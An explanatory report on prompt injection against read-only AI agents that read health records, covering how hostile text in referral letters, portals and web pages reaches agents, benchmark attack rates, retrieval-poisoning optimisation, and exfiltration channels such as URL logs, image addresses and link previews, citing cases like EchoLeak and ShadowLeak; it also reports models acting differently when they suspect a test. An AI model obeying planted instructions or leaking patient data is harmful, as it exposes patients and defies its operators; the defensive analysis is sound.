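# Prompt injection and read-only AI agents with access to health records

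## What a read-only health agent is and why hidden instructions matter to it

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls software tools, often over several steps, to complete a task. A read-only agent has tools that retrieve data, and its builders do not intend it to change records or send messages. In health care, such an agent looks up a patient's notes, test results and prescriptions to answer a question or write a summary. Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is an attack in which someone with no authority to instruct the model puts instructions in text it will process, and the model follows them.

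Part of any medical record comes from outside the organisation that keeps it, as letters from other practices, scanned documents or messages from patients. A read-only health agent has to read this text to be useful, so anyone who can put an instruction in it may be able to steer the agent. The agent cannot alter a prescription on that person's behalf because it has no write access, but it can still look up information, and its users still act on its answers.

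### Products that already read health records

Patients in the United States can already give a general-purpose assistant access to their records. HealthEx, a company that gathers a person's records from all their care providers, offers a connector (an add-on that links a model to an outside service) for Anthropic's assistant Claude. The connector's directory entry, Anthropic's *HealthEx*, lists nine tools. One fetches health records in general, seven fetch specific kinds (medications, laboratory results, vital signs, allergies, immunisations, conditions and the care plan), and one searches the data. None of the names suggests that a tool can change records. But Anthropic warns in the entry that it does not control which tools developers offer and cannot verify that they work as intended or will stay the same. The list is good evidence of the connector's purpose, but weaker evidence that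 it will always be read-only.

HealthEx uses two standards to give Claude access to health records. The first is Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), which its publisher, the standards body HL7, describes as "a standard for exchanging healthcare information electronically". The second is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside data and tools. HealthEx collects records through FHIR interfaces and serves parts of them to Claude from an MCP server, as the trade outlet HIT Consultant (2026) reported. The patient first proves their identity with a government document, logs in to each provider's portal and authorises access for up to a year, according to Anthropic's *Using the HealthEx Connector in Claude*.

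OpenAI began rolling out a similar feature, Health in ChatGPT, to US users on 23 July 2026. More than 300 million people a week were already bringing health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The feature reads data from Apple Health, supported US hospital systems, and two other health companies, One Medical and Function Health. According to OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, it cannot edit a provider's records or write to Apple Health or any other connected account. It can change its own Health profile, which lists the user's conditions, medications and family history, and conversations about health can leave memories that affect later ones. "Read-only" therefore accurately describes how the feature treats outside records, but not the product as a whole. ChatGPT may also use health data in any conversation, including one where another connected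 plugin can send things to other people. OpenAI has added extra checks for that kind of action.

Clinicians have comparable systems. In January 2026, Anthropic advertised that Claude could sort patient messages, referrals and handoffs for care teams. Stanford Medicine built ChatEHR, which gives a language model a patient's record, and opened it to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers in September 2025. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,075 trained users ran about 23,000 sessions in the first three months. Summaries were the most common task, at 30% of queries. More than half of the sessions used records from other organisations, and the material that reached the system outside the FHIR format included referral records. The model in ChatEHR makes fewer choices than a full agent does, because the user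 picks the data sources and dates and the software then loads the record.

### The clinic agent and how it calls a tool

Consider an invented example, the clinic agent. A clinic with 8,000 patients uses it to summarise referral letters. It has tools that search for patients and fetch their notes, laboratory results and medications. Some versions can also open web pages, for instance to check a treatment guideline. A nurse asks it to summarise the referral letter for one patient, and the following happens:

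1. The clinic's software sends the model the nurse's request, together with a description of each tool and the inputs it takes.
2. The model produces a structured request: the name of a tool, here the patient search, and the inputs for it.
3. The clinic's software runs the search.
4. The software sends the model the whole conversation again, with the tool request and its result added at the end.
5. The model either produces another tool request, perhaps for the letter and then for the patient's current medications, or writes the summary, which ends the loop.

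The model never runs anything on its own, according to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*. This matters for security because the ordinary code between the model and the patient database can reject the model's requests. The exception is tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search and web page fetching. The customer's software is usually notified of these calls only after they have happened.

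In step 4, the software re-sends the earlier text each time, so a letter that the model read early in the task is still in its input whenever it chooses another tool. A sentence planted in that letter can therefore take effect later.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

The nurse's request and the referral letter reach the model as parts of one long sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). The interface labels each of them, but the labels are also tokens in that sequence. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that Claude's interface puts a tool result, such as the referral letter, in its own type of block inside a message with the "user" role, while some other companies' interfaces give tool results a separate role.

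The user's own words make up very little of what the agent reads. Shah and colleagues counted over 19 billion tokens across those 23,000 sessions, or roughly 800,000 per session, of which a clinician's question may take up thirty. Most of the rest is the health record, which many people have written.

Older software had a related problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name on a web form, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the command in advance and passing the user's text separately, so that the database cannot interpret it as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that language models have no equivalent. A language model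 doesn't process instructions and data separately; it predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to give priority to some passages, or mark others as data, but on this account they are adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

Experiments support his view, at least for the models whose internals researchers have been able to examine. Developers separate the parts of the sequence with role tags, which mark a passage as coming from, for example, the user or a tool. The model is supposed to treat text under a tool tag as information, never as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags have that effect inside the model. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which tag a passage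 carried. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. If the tags had determined the role the model assigned to the text, the classifier would have identified it as tool output. Across four models, it still gave a probability of 76 to 88% that the words came from the user, and never more than 20% that they came from a tool, which shows that wording that sounded like a user outweighed the label.

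A planted command was also more likely to work when the agent misread it more strongly as user text. In 1,000 attempts against an agent that was summarising a web page, Ye and colleagues kept the planted command the same and varied the text around it. The agent sent out the target file in 2% of the attempts where the command registered least as user text, and in 70% of those where it registered most. The task was similar to the nurse's, which also involved summarising a document that somebody else wrote.

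These models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and it is not known whether the result holds for the largest models. Models do refuse many planted commands, which Ye and colleagues attribute mostly to training on familiar attacks. That would explain why models with near-perfect scores on standard tests still fail against people who keep changing the wording. David C expects that the flaw may never go away entirely, while Ye and colleagues hope for models that really do separate roles internally. The disagreement makes little difference to a clinic that wants an agent this year, because on both accounts the tag on the referral letter is not a security boundary.

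### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the user enters the malicious instructions. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a poorly secured hospital system to disregard its instructions and list every patient with HIV. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never uses the system, and the instructions are in content that the model retrieves. Goh and colleagues note that in a health record system this could be an imported clinical note or an outside document. David C describes a case from recruitment in which an applicant hides a line of text in a CV, and the model that scores CVs approves the applicant for interview. A referral letter could carry a hidden line to the clinic agent in the same way, and the nurse may have no way of seeing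 it.

Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, although the two are often confused. A jailbreaker wants the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and might present a request for dangerous medical advice as fiction. The two overlap, since a user can jailbreak a chatbot by imitating the developer's instructions. But an injected instruction need not involve anything forbidden. The clinic agent fetches patients' medication lists all day, so training it to refuse dangerous requests would not lead it to refuse an injected request for a list, even though the request came from someone who should not be instructing the agent.

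Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with wide privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Someone who writes a referral letter has no login to the clinic's records, but could hide instructions in the letter to exploit the agent's access. David C therefore advises designers to assume that a successful injection can do as much harm as an attacker could with the agent's tools. For the clinic agent, that means asking what a hostile stranger could do if they could search the records of 8,000 patients.

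### What "read-only" rules out, and what it leaves

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a developer can label a tool as read-only, meaning that it does not modify its environment. According to the project's blog post on these labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the label is a hint that the protocol does not enforce. Even an accurate label covers only modification. A tool that opens a web page changes nothing in the clinic's records, but the website's operator can see the request.

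That request is an outbound channel, meaning any path by which something the agent does becomes visible outside the protected system. Exfiltration is the transfer of data to someone not entitled to it, and it requires an outbound channel. Misuse is harmful reading or use of health data, whether or not anything reaches an outsider. For example, the clinic agent might open the records of patients the letter doesn't concern, or give the nurse a summary that leaves out an allergy. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment on misuse in which instructions hidden in text or images made models markedly worse at detecting malignant lesions, a failure that could harm a patient even though no data was stolen.

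In the United States, much of the data at stake is protected health information (PHI), a legal term from the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). HHS, the federal health department, defines PHI as information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person, or could reasonably be used to identify them, and that a "covered entity" or one of its contractors holds or transmits. Covered entities include health plans and providers that handle standard transactions, such as claims, electronically. A referral letter in a covered clinic's files is PHI. The rule restricts how the clinic uses the letter as well as to whom it discloses it, so misuse within the clinic can also have legal consequences. The status of a patient's own copy depends on who holds it. HIPAA requires covered entities to have a contract with contractors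 that handle PHI for them. OpenAI does not offer this contract for Health in ChatGPT and points clinics to separate products.

Whoever sets up or approves the clinic agent therefore needs to know what can still go wrong when the agent cannot write, and which controls change that.

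## Tracing how hostile text reaches the agent and how often it is obeyed

Someone assessing the clinic agent can start by listing everything the model will read, along with who can write each item and who looks at it first. The table gives the usual answers, though clinics differ.

| What the agent reads | Who can write it | Who looks at it first |
|---|---|---|
| Portal messages | Any patient with an account, or anyone using that account | The member of staff who opens the inbox, or nobody if the agent sorts it |
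| Referral letters and scanned PDFs | Staff at the referring practice, or anyone who can send the clinic a convincing letter | Reception staff, who match the letter to a patient |
| Images | Patients who upload photographs, and outside imaging centres | A clinician, who looks at the picture and seldom at small print in it |
| Imported records | Everyone who can write in the other organisation's records | The other organisation, under its own rules |
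| Reference documents | Clinic staff, and the publishers whose guidelines they store | Whoever chose the document, usually once |
| Web pages | The site's operator, and often advertisers and commenters | Nobody at the clinic |
| Descriptions of third-party tools | The tool's developer | Whoever approved the tool, on the day they approved it |

Most of these checks exist for another purpose. A receptionist who files a referral letter checks that it belongs to the right patient and reaches the right doctor, and sees only the visible page. The model may receive text that the receptionist did not see. A PDF can carry a text layer separate from the visible page, and software that extracts this layer also picks up white letters on a white background or type too small to read. If the letter is a scanned image with no text layer, text-recognition software may pick up faint print that the receptionist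 missed.

Portal messages are the easiest place to plant hostile text, although the account identifies the sender. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in similar fields, such as the text of a message or review, to test agents that call tools. For agents that operate a web page, they used sidebars, advertisements and other places an attacker might control.

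Imported records are harder to judge, because the clinic takes on the other organisation's exposure to hostile text. If a hospital keeps patients' messages in its records and the clinic imports them, those patients can put text in front of the clinic's agent without contacting the clinic. This path is common, as the figures for Stanford's ChatEHR showed. Copying also makes the origin of a sentence harder to trace. When a doctor pastes a paragraph from an outside letter into a progress note, the record lists the doctor as the author, so a rule that distrusts only outside documents will miss the paragraph.

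The clinic's software sends tool descriptions to the model with every request, so a hostile description is present in every patient's task without a search having to find it. A developer who hosts a tool on their own server can also change its description after the clinic has approved it.

### One hostile letter, step by step

Suppose the clinic receives a letter referring a patient to a heart specialist. Near the bottom, in type too faint to notice, the letter contains an instruction for AI software to look up a different patient's medications.

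1. The clinic's software converts the letter to text and stores it in the patient's record. The planted passage has no effect yet, and may sit there for months.
2. A nurse asks for a summary. The model requests the letter, and the clinic's software fetches it and adds the full text to the model's input.
3. The model processes the letter together with the nurse's request. The letter carries a label that marks it as a tool result, but the experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that the wording of the passage can outweigh the label.
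4. The model ignores the passage, stops work, or follows the instruction.
5. If it follows the instruction, its next output is a structured request for the other patient's medications. The request has the same form as any legitimate one, and the clinic's software runs it if the agent's account has access to that patient.
6. The software adds the medications to the model's input. The model then writes the summary, which may look entirely normal to the nurse.

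Ordinary software can first detect the attack at step 5, because the attack produces no action before then. At step 6 the medication data is still inside the clinic's system, and whether it can leave depends on what else the agent can do.

Models that resist the instruction at step 4 don't always tell the nurse why. The security vendor Reco found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned nearly identical safety scores on its attack tests. Opus 4.8 usually explained what was suspicious and declined, while Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, against 1% for Opus 4.8. A nurse can report the letter after reading an explanation, but will probably try again after seeing a blank screen, and the model may obey the instruction on the next attempt.

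A stored letter gives its author a new attempt each time somebody asks for a summary of it, because a model can respond differently to the same text on different occasions. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time, though at least half worked again on Claude and GPT models.

### Getting past the search

In the clinic agent's main job, step 2 succeeds for the attacker because the nurse asks for that specific letter. It also succeeds when a system loads a patient's whole record. It is less certain to succeed when the agent has to search a large collection, for instance to answer a question about all recent cardiology referrals.

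Many search systems store each document with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They convert the user's question into an embedding too and return the few documents whose embeddings are most similar to it. The search ranks a hostile document against every genuine document on the subject, and if it does not return the hostile one, the model never reads the instruction.

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection this gives. They used 11 standard document collections, one with 8.8 million documents, on subjects including news, finance and scientific research. When they added malicious text without adapting it to the search, ordinary questions never retrieved it. Earlier experiments had mostly avoided the problem, for example by putting the attack in the latest email and having the user ask about that email.

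The researchers then divided the planted text into two parts. The attack fragment, *d*, contains the instruction. The trigger fragment, *x*, is a short string in front of it that serves only to attract the search. For a user's question *q* and an embedding model *E*, the attacker looks for the *x* that gives the highest value of

f(x) = sim(E(q), E(x + d))

Here *x + d* is the two fragments joined together, and *sim* is cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when two embeddings point in more similar directions. In these experiments the search returned the five highest-scoring documents. The attacker cannot see the rest of the collection, so does not know what score is needed to be among them, but can keep raising *f(x)* until the budget runs out. To raise it, Chang and colleagues' program generated random strings, scored them through the embedding model's ordinary interface,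 and favoured tokens from the best ones in the next batch.

With as few as ten added tokens, the search returned the malicious text almost every time, across all 11 collections and eight embedding models. The attack cost as little as $0.21 per targeted question on OpenAI's embedding models. In a full test, a user asked a system of several cooperating agents to summarise emails on a common topic. A single poisoned email made GPT-4o send out SSH keys, which give access to remote computers, in about 80% of trials. The defences Chang and colleagues tried did not reliably keep the malicious text out of the search results.

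GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones would follow the instruction less often. The retrieval result is more durable because the embedding model selects the documents before the language model processes them. A clinic that upgrades its language model therefore keeps the same weakness in its search. The attacker must guess roughly what users will ask and have access to the same embedding model, and the collections contained no patient records. But clinic staff ask many predictable questions, and a letter written to match one of them could be retrieved when a nurse is working on another patient's care.

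### How often current models obey

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results on a benchmark built by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Its scenarios cover coding, calling tools and operating a graphical interface, and the attackers' aims include stealing private data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model followed the planted instruction in 0.1% of single attempts, and that the attacker succeeded at least once within 15 attempts in 1.0% of cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attacker success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts. Both models date from September 2026, and both companies released successors in November.

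Results for slightly older models show how much the numbers depend on which attacks are in the set. Gray Swan updates the benchmark as attackers find new methods. Anthropic's September results cover 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, including nine scenarios and 670 attacks that its earlier results lacked. OpenAI used a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks. The July results come from Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

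| Model | July: 1 attempt | July: within 15 | September: 1 attempt | September: within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 2.8% | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% | – | 27.0% |

All three models with results in both months did worse in September. Claude Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts more than doubled. The new attacks are the most likely reason, but Gray Swan also changed how it tests Claude, which it now runs with classifiers that can pass a risky-looking request to an older model.

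The table allows only a rough comparison between companies. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public interfaces, which may include such protections. OpenAI says the tested version of Astra had its safeguards enabled.

The type of task matters at least as much to a clinic as the choice of company. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases when it operated a graphical interface, 0.3% when it wrote code, and 0.0% when it called tools. The clinic agent calls tools, so it falls in the group with the lowest rate. It would move to the group with the highest rate if the clinic had it click through its ordinary records software instead. The gap was even wider for an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that it resisted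 all 200 attempts in a restricted coding setting, but that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface with no added safeguards.

### The competition that produced such attacks

Gray Swan takes its attacks from public competitions, and Dziemian and colleagues describe one. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

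Each participant controlled one passage in something the agent would read, such as an email, a file or a web page. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without any sign of it in the answer to the user. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails. The planted text made the agent mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Programs checked the agent's actions, and a separate judge scored its answer for concealment.

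Attackers' success rate in the competition was highest against agents that called tools, at 4.82%, compared with 3.13% against agents that operated a computer and 2.51% against those that wrote code. The scenarios for tool-calling agents included health care. Fable 5.1, however, resisted attacks best when calling tools, so a clinic should look up the result for its own model and type of task rather than assume that calling tools is safe in general.

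Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which tool call they needed to cause. An attacker writing a referral letter would have to guess both. But the rates are too low for a clinic's purposes, because they mostly leave out harmful actions that the agent's answer revealed. Disclosing a patient's medications is a breach whether or not the agent's summary mentions it. Including those actions, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its published rate.

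A model with a low average attack success rate can still be vulnerable in particular scenarios. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants beat it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate as attempts continued, so participants had not run out of successful attacks when the competition closed.

Attacks often carried over from one model to another. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. An attacker who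 doesn't know which model a clinic uses can therefore develop attacks on a strong model and expect a fair chance that they will work on the clinic's.

A clinic also cannot infer a model's resistance to prompt injection from its general ability. Across the 13 models, scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with the attack success rate (−0.31, not statistically significant). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

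### What repeated attempts add

If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, and no attempt affected another, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

For Claude Opus 5 in the July test, *p* was 0.002. Fifteen independent attempts would give 1 − 0.998^15, or 3.0%, but the measured figure was 2.0%. Rounding explains some of the gap, since a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. The gap was much larger for Claude Opus 4.5 on a different Gray Swan test, which used very strong attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that these attacks succeeded in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Independent attempts would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten and more than 99% within 100.

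The formula overestimates because scenarios differ in difficulty and the published figures are averages across them, as OpenAI notes about its own. If 96 out of 100 agents never obey a planted instruction and the other four obey it 5% of the time, the average for a single attempt is 0.2%, the same as for Opus 5. Over 15 attempts, each of those four has a 54% chance of obeying at least once, while the extra attempts have no effect on the other 96. The average is then 2.1%, close to the measured 2.0%.

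The average across 100 agents is less reassuring than it sounds for a clinic that runs only one. An attacker who sends 15 letters has better than even odds of success if the clinic's agent resembles one of the weak four, but even 1,000 of the same letters will achieve nothing if it resembles one of the others. The clinic can find out which kind it has only by testing its own system.

The average is more useful for estimating the total harm from an attack on many clinics. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. At a rate of 0.1%, if agents at a thousand clinics each read the same hostile letter once, it would succeed about once on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. The rate applies only to hostile letters, so a clinic that handles 1,000 ordinary referrals should not expect one of them to take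 over its agent.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed benchmark contains attacks that worked on earlier models. Developers can train against similar attacks, but a determined attacker will look for new ones. Anthropic warns that fixed benchmarks can create a false sense of security, and its own tests with an automated attacker show how much they can understate the risk.

The attacker, a Gray Swan tool called Shade, refines its attacks by learning from failures. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. Claude Sonnet 5, with extended reasoning on, obeyed in 0.3% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. This version succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against the same model in the same scenarios, and it beat 36 of the 40 scenarios, up from seven.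 Against Claude Opus 5, the share of successful attempts rose from 2.68% to 90.93%.

The result for Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret because a safety classifier passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, but every success came on a request passed to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and never obeyed the hostile text. An additional check that inspects tool results before the model acts on them cut the overall success rate to 12.80%, though the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

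These handovers could matter to a clinic that has chosen a model for its resistance to injection. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still passes most biology research tasks to an older model, although it blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 did. A classifier could mistake a request to summarise a referral letter for biology research, and an attacker might include text meant to trigger it. The clinic should find out how often a different model processes its letters.

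Shade had advantages that the writer of a referral letter would lack. It practised on the exact scenarios in the test and could see which attempts worked. An outsider usually does not know how the clinic has set up its agent, and each failed letter increases the risk that someone will notice. But if the clinic's agent is a commercial product, an attacker may be able to get the same product and practise on it privately. Adaptation also doesn't always work. When Fable 5.1 operated a graphical interface, another version of Shade succeeded in only two of 2,800 attempts.

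OpenAI also uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Because OpenAI also trains its models against such attackers, the result is better evidence of resistance to familiar methods than to new ones.

Help Net Security reports that the newest models, Fable 5.2 and its twin, Mythos 5.2, more often expressed suspicion that they were in a test than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

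*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI found more signs of the same test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A model that is more careful when it suspects a test could do better on a benchmark than on a real referral letter.

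## Listing the ways data can leave through tools that only read

A hostile referral letter may get the clinic agent to look up another patient's medications, but the attacker still needs a way to see them, such as an email tool. In *Emerging Cyber Attack Risks of Medical AI Agents*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave medical agents a web browser and an email tool, then planted text on web pages telling the agents to email the user's conversation history to an outside address. This was one of four attacks they tried, and they report that such attacks can succeed against agents built on most mainstream models. A read-only agent has no email tool, so the attacker has to get the data out through a tool built for reading.

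### Why a request to read also sends something

To read a web page, a computer has to send the page's address to the server that holds it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log these addresses. Whoever makes the request can write almost anything after the site's name. If the agent requests an address on an attacker's site that ends with a patient's name and medications, the attacker can read them in the log, even if no page exists at that address.

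A search query also sends data out, because the search company receives the words. When the clinic agent asks an outside service whether two drugs interact, the service's operator receives the names of both drugs and anything else the model included in the query.

Data can leak through a read-only tool only if the agent can vary part of a request based on what it has read and an attacker can observe that part. Some channels also require the user to click something, but most require the user only to ask an ordinary question.

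| Channel | Where the request comes from | What the attacker must be able to see | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page the agent opens | The AI company's servers, or the clinic's | The log of a website they control | Give the agent an ordinary task |
| Remote image in an answer | The user's browser or mail program | The log of the server that the image address leads to | Open the answer |
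| Link in an answer | The user's browser | The log of the linked site | Click the link |
| Link preview in a chat app | The chat app | The log of the linked site | Nothing once the agent has replied |
| Free-text query or tool input | The agent's software | What the outside service receives or stores | Give the agent an ordinary task |
| Answer shown to the wrong reader | No outside request needed | The answer itself | Nothing if the agent posts it automatically, otherwise pass it on |
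| Shared memory | No outside request needed | A later answer that draws on the same memory | Nothing further, if the attacker can also use that memory |
| Internal service shared between accounts | The environment where the agent runs code | The same service, from the attacker's own account | Send an ordinary message |
| Domain-name look-up | The environment where the agent runs code | Look-ups for a domain they own | Send an ordinary message |

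### Pages that the agent opens

*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and then writes a report. Radware connected Deep Research to a Gmail account and sent that account an email containing hidden instructions. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the agent took an employee's name and address from another message and opened a URL containing them. The user did not have to click anything and saw no sign of the leak.

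Early versions of the attack failed because the agent recognised the request as suspicious or opened the page without attaching the data. Radware reported a 100% success rate in repeated tests once the email included an instruction to encode the data first, so that the software opening the page received only a meaningless-looking string. Radware told OpenAI about the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

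The request in ShadowLeak came from OpenAI's servers, so a web filter or security program on the user's side could not block or record it. The same would apply to a clinic whose agent uses a web tool that the AI company hosts, and the clinic's own network logs would not show the request.

OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it received them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this. An email from Radware's researchers supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit, plus one for a space, and the agent spelled out the stolen text by opening the addresses one after another. To keep the characters in order, the researchers made a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. They reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December.

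A similar method worked against Claude seven months later. Claude's web-fetch tool could not open addresses that Claude had composed. It could open addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul exploited this last permission. Paul built a website with instructions for Claude to find the user's profile by following links letter by letter. Claude had the user's details in its memory of past conversations, so its choice of links revealed the user's name, home city and employer.

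Paul's site showed the instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder for a person to spot. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it removed the tool's ability to follow links on fetched pages. OpenAI and Anthropic had both prevented their agents from writing web addresses, but an agent can also reveal information through its choice of which address to open.

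### Images, links and previews in the answer

An agent with no web tool can still leak data through its answer. Many chat interfaces let a model include an image by giving the image's address. The user's browser then requests the image automatically, and the address can contain patient data.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the best-known case, a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. This assistant can read an employee's emails and files but could not send emails on its own. The attacker sent the employee an email with instructions worded as ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question and it retrieved that email, Copilot put confidential details into an image address in its answer. The employee's browser then requested the image from that address, which sent the details to the attacker.

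Microsoft had defences against several steps of this attack, and Aim Security got past all of them:

- A classifier looked for injected instructions, but missed these because they read like a request to the employee.
- A filter removed outside links from answers, but did not recognise a less common way of writing them.
- The browser could load images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request.

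At most, the employee would have noticed what looked like a broken image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before public disclosure in June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

A flaw in the email program Superhuman put medical information at risk in a similar way. Willison noted in January 2026 that when a user asked the program's AI assistant to summarise recent mail, a hostile email could make the assistant send out the contents of dozens of other messages. The assistant put the contents in an image address that led to a Google form, which stored them, so the attacker did not need a server. Superhuman has since issued a fix.

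Data can also leak after the agent has finished. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a May 2026 attack on an agent that normally asks for permission before it sends a message. Copilot Cowork did not ask when the recipient was the user, and the user could not change this. PromptArmor hid five lines of instructions in an 81-line skill file, a reusable set of directions that the user uploads. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent sent them a Teams message containing images. The image addresses included links that let anyone who had them download the user's files. Opening the message sent these links to the attacker.

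The attack succeeded in all five trials. PromptArmor presented it as a risk in the product's design rather than a specific bug, and reported no fix. When an agent emails a summary to the nurse who asked for it, the email can leak data if the nurse's mail program loads outside images. Many clinics would see no danger in letting an agent send that email.

A link in an answer can give the attacker the same information as an image, but only if the user clicks it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which the assistant searched the user's inbox and put what it found into a link in invisible characters. Requiring a click is weak protection when the link looks like a reference. Qiu and colleagues planted text telling medical agents to cite a malicious address as their source, and nurses who are careful to check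 sources are more likely to click such a link.

Some chat apps, including Slack and Telegram, can request a linked page to build a preview of it, so no one has to click the link. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that this request gives the attacker the same data as a click, as soon as the agent replies. OpenClaw, a popular agent, was exposed by default when people used it through Telegram, although a setting turns the previews off. A clinic that connects its agent to a staff chat app may therefore create another way for data to leave, without giving the agent any new tool.

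### Queries and inputs to outside services

A free-text query helps an attacker only if they can see what the outside service receives. The developer of a third-party tool can see every input, and could use the tool's description to request more patient detail than the task needs. But if a reputable company runs the service, an attacker who wrote a hostile letter would need access to that company's logs. For most outsiders, a web page they control is a much easier channel.

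Free-text queries can expose patient data even when nobody has attacked the agent. A model looking for a treatment guideline may add the patient's age, town and rare diagnosis to the search, because specific queries can return better results. The clinic then depends on how well the search provider protects that data.

An experiment by the security researcher HD Moore suggests that some companies protect the data in prompts poorly. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, reports that Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a different fake secret, such as a password or a unique web address, and went to only one provider, so any attempt to use a secret showed where it had leaked. Three providers had suffered breaches without knowing it, and some companies that resell access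 to AI services had kept logs of the prompts.

The prompts contained no health data, so the experiment doesn't measure how often medical queries leak. Moore could detect these leaks only because somebody tried to use what they had found. A leaked diagnosis can't be used to log in to anything, so the clinic might never learn that someone had read it.

### Answers, memory and internal services that others can reach

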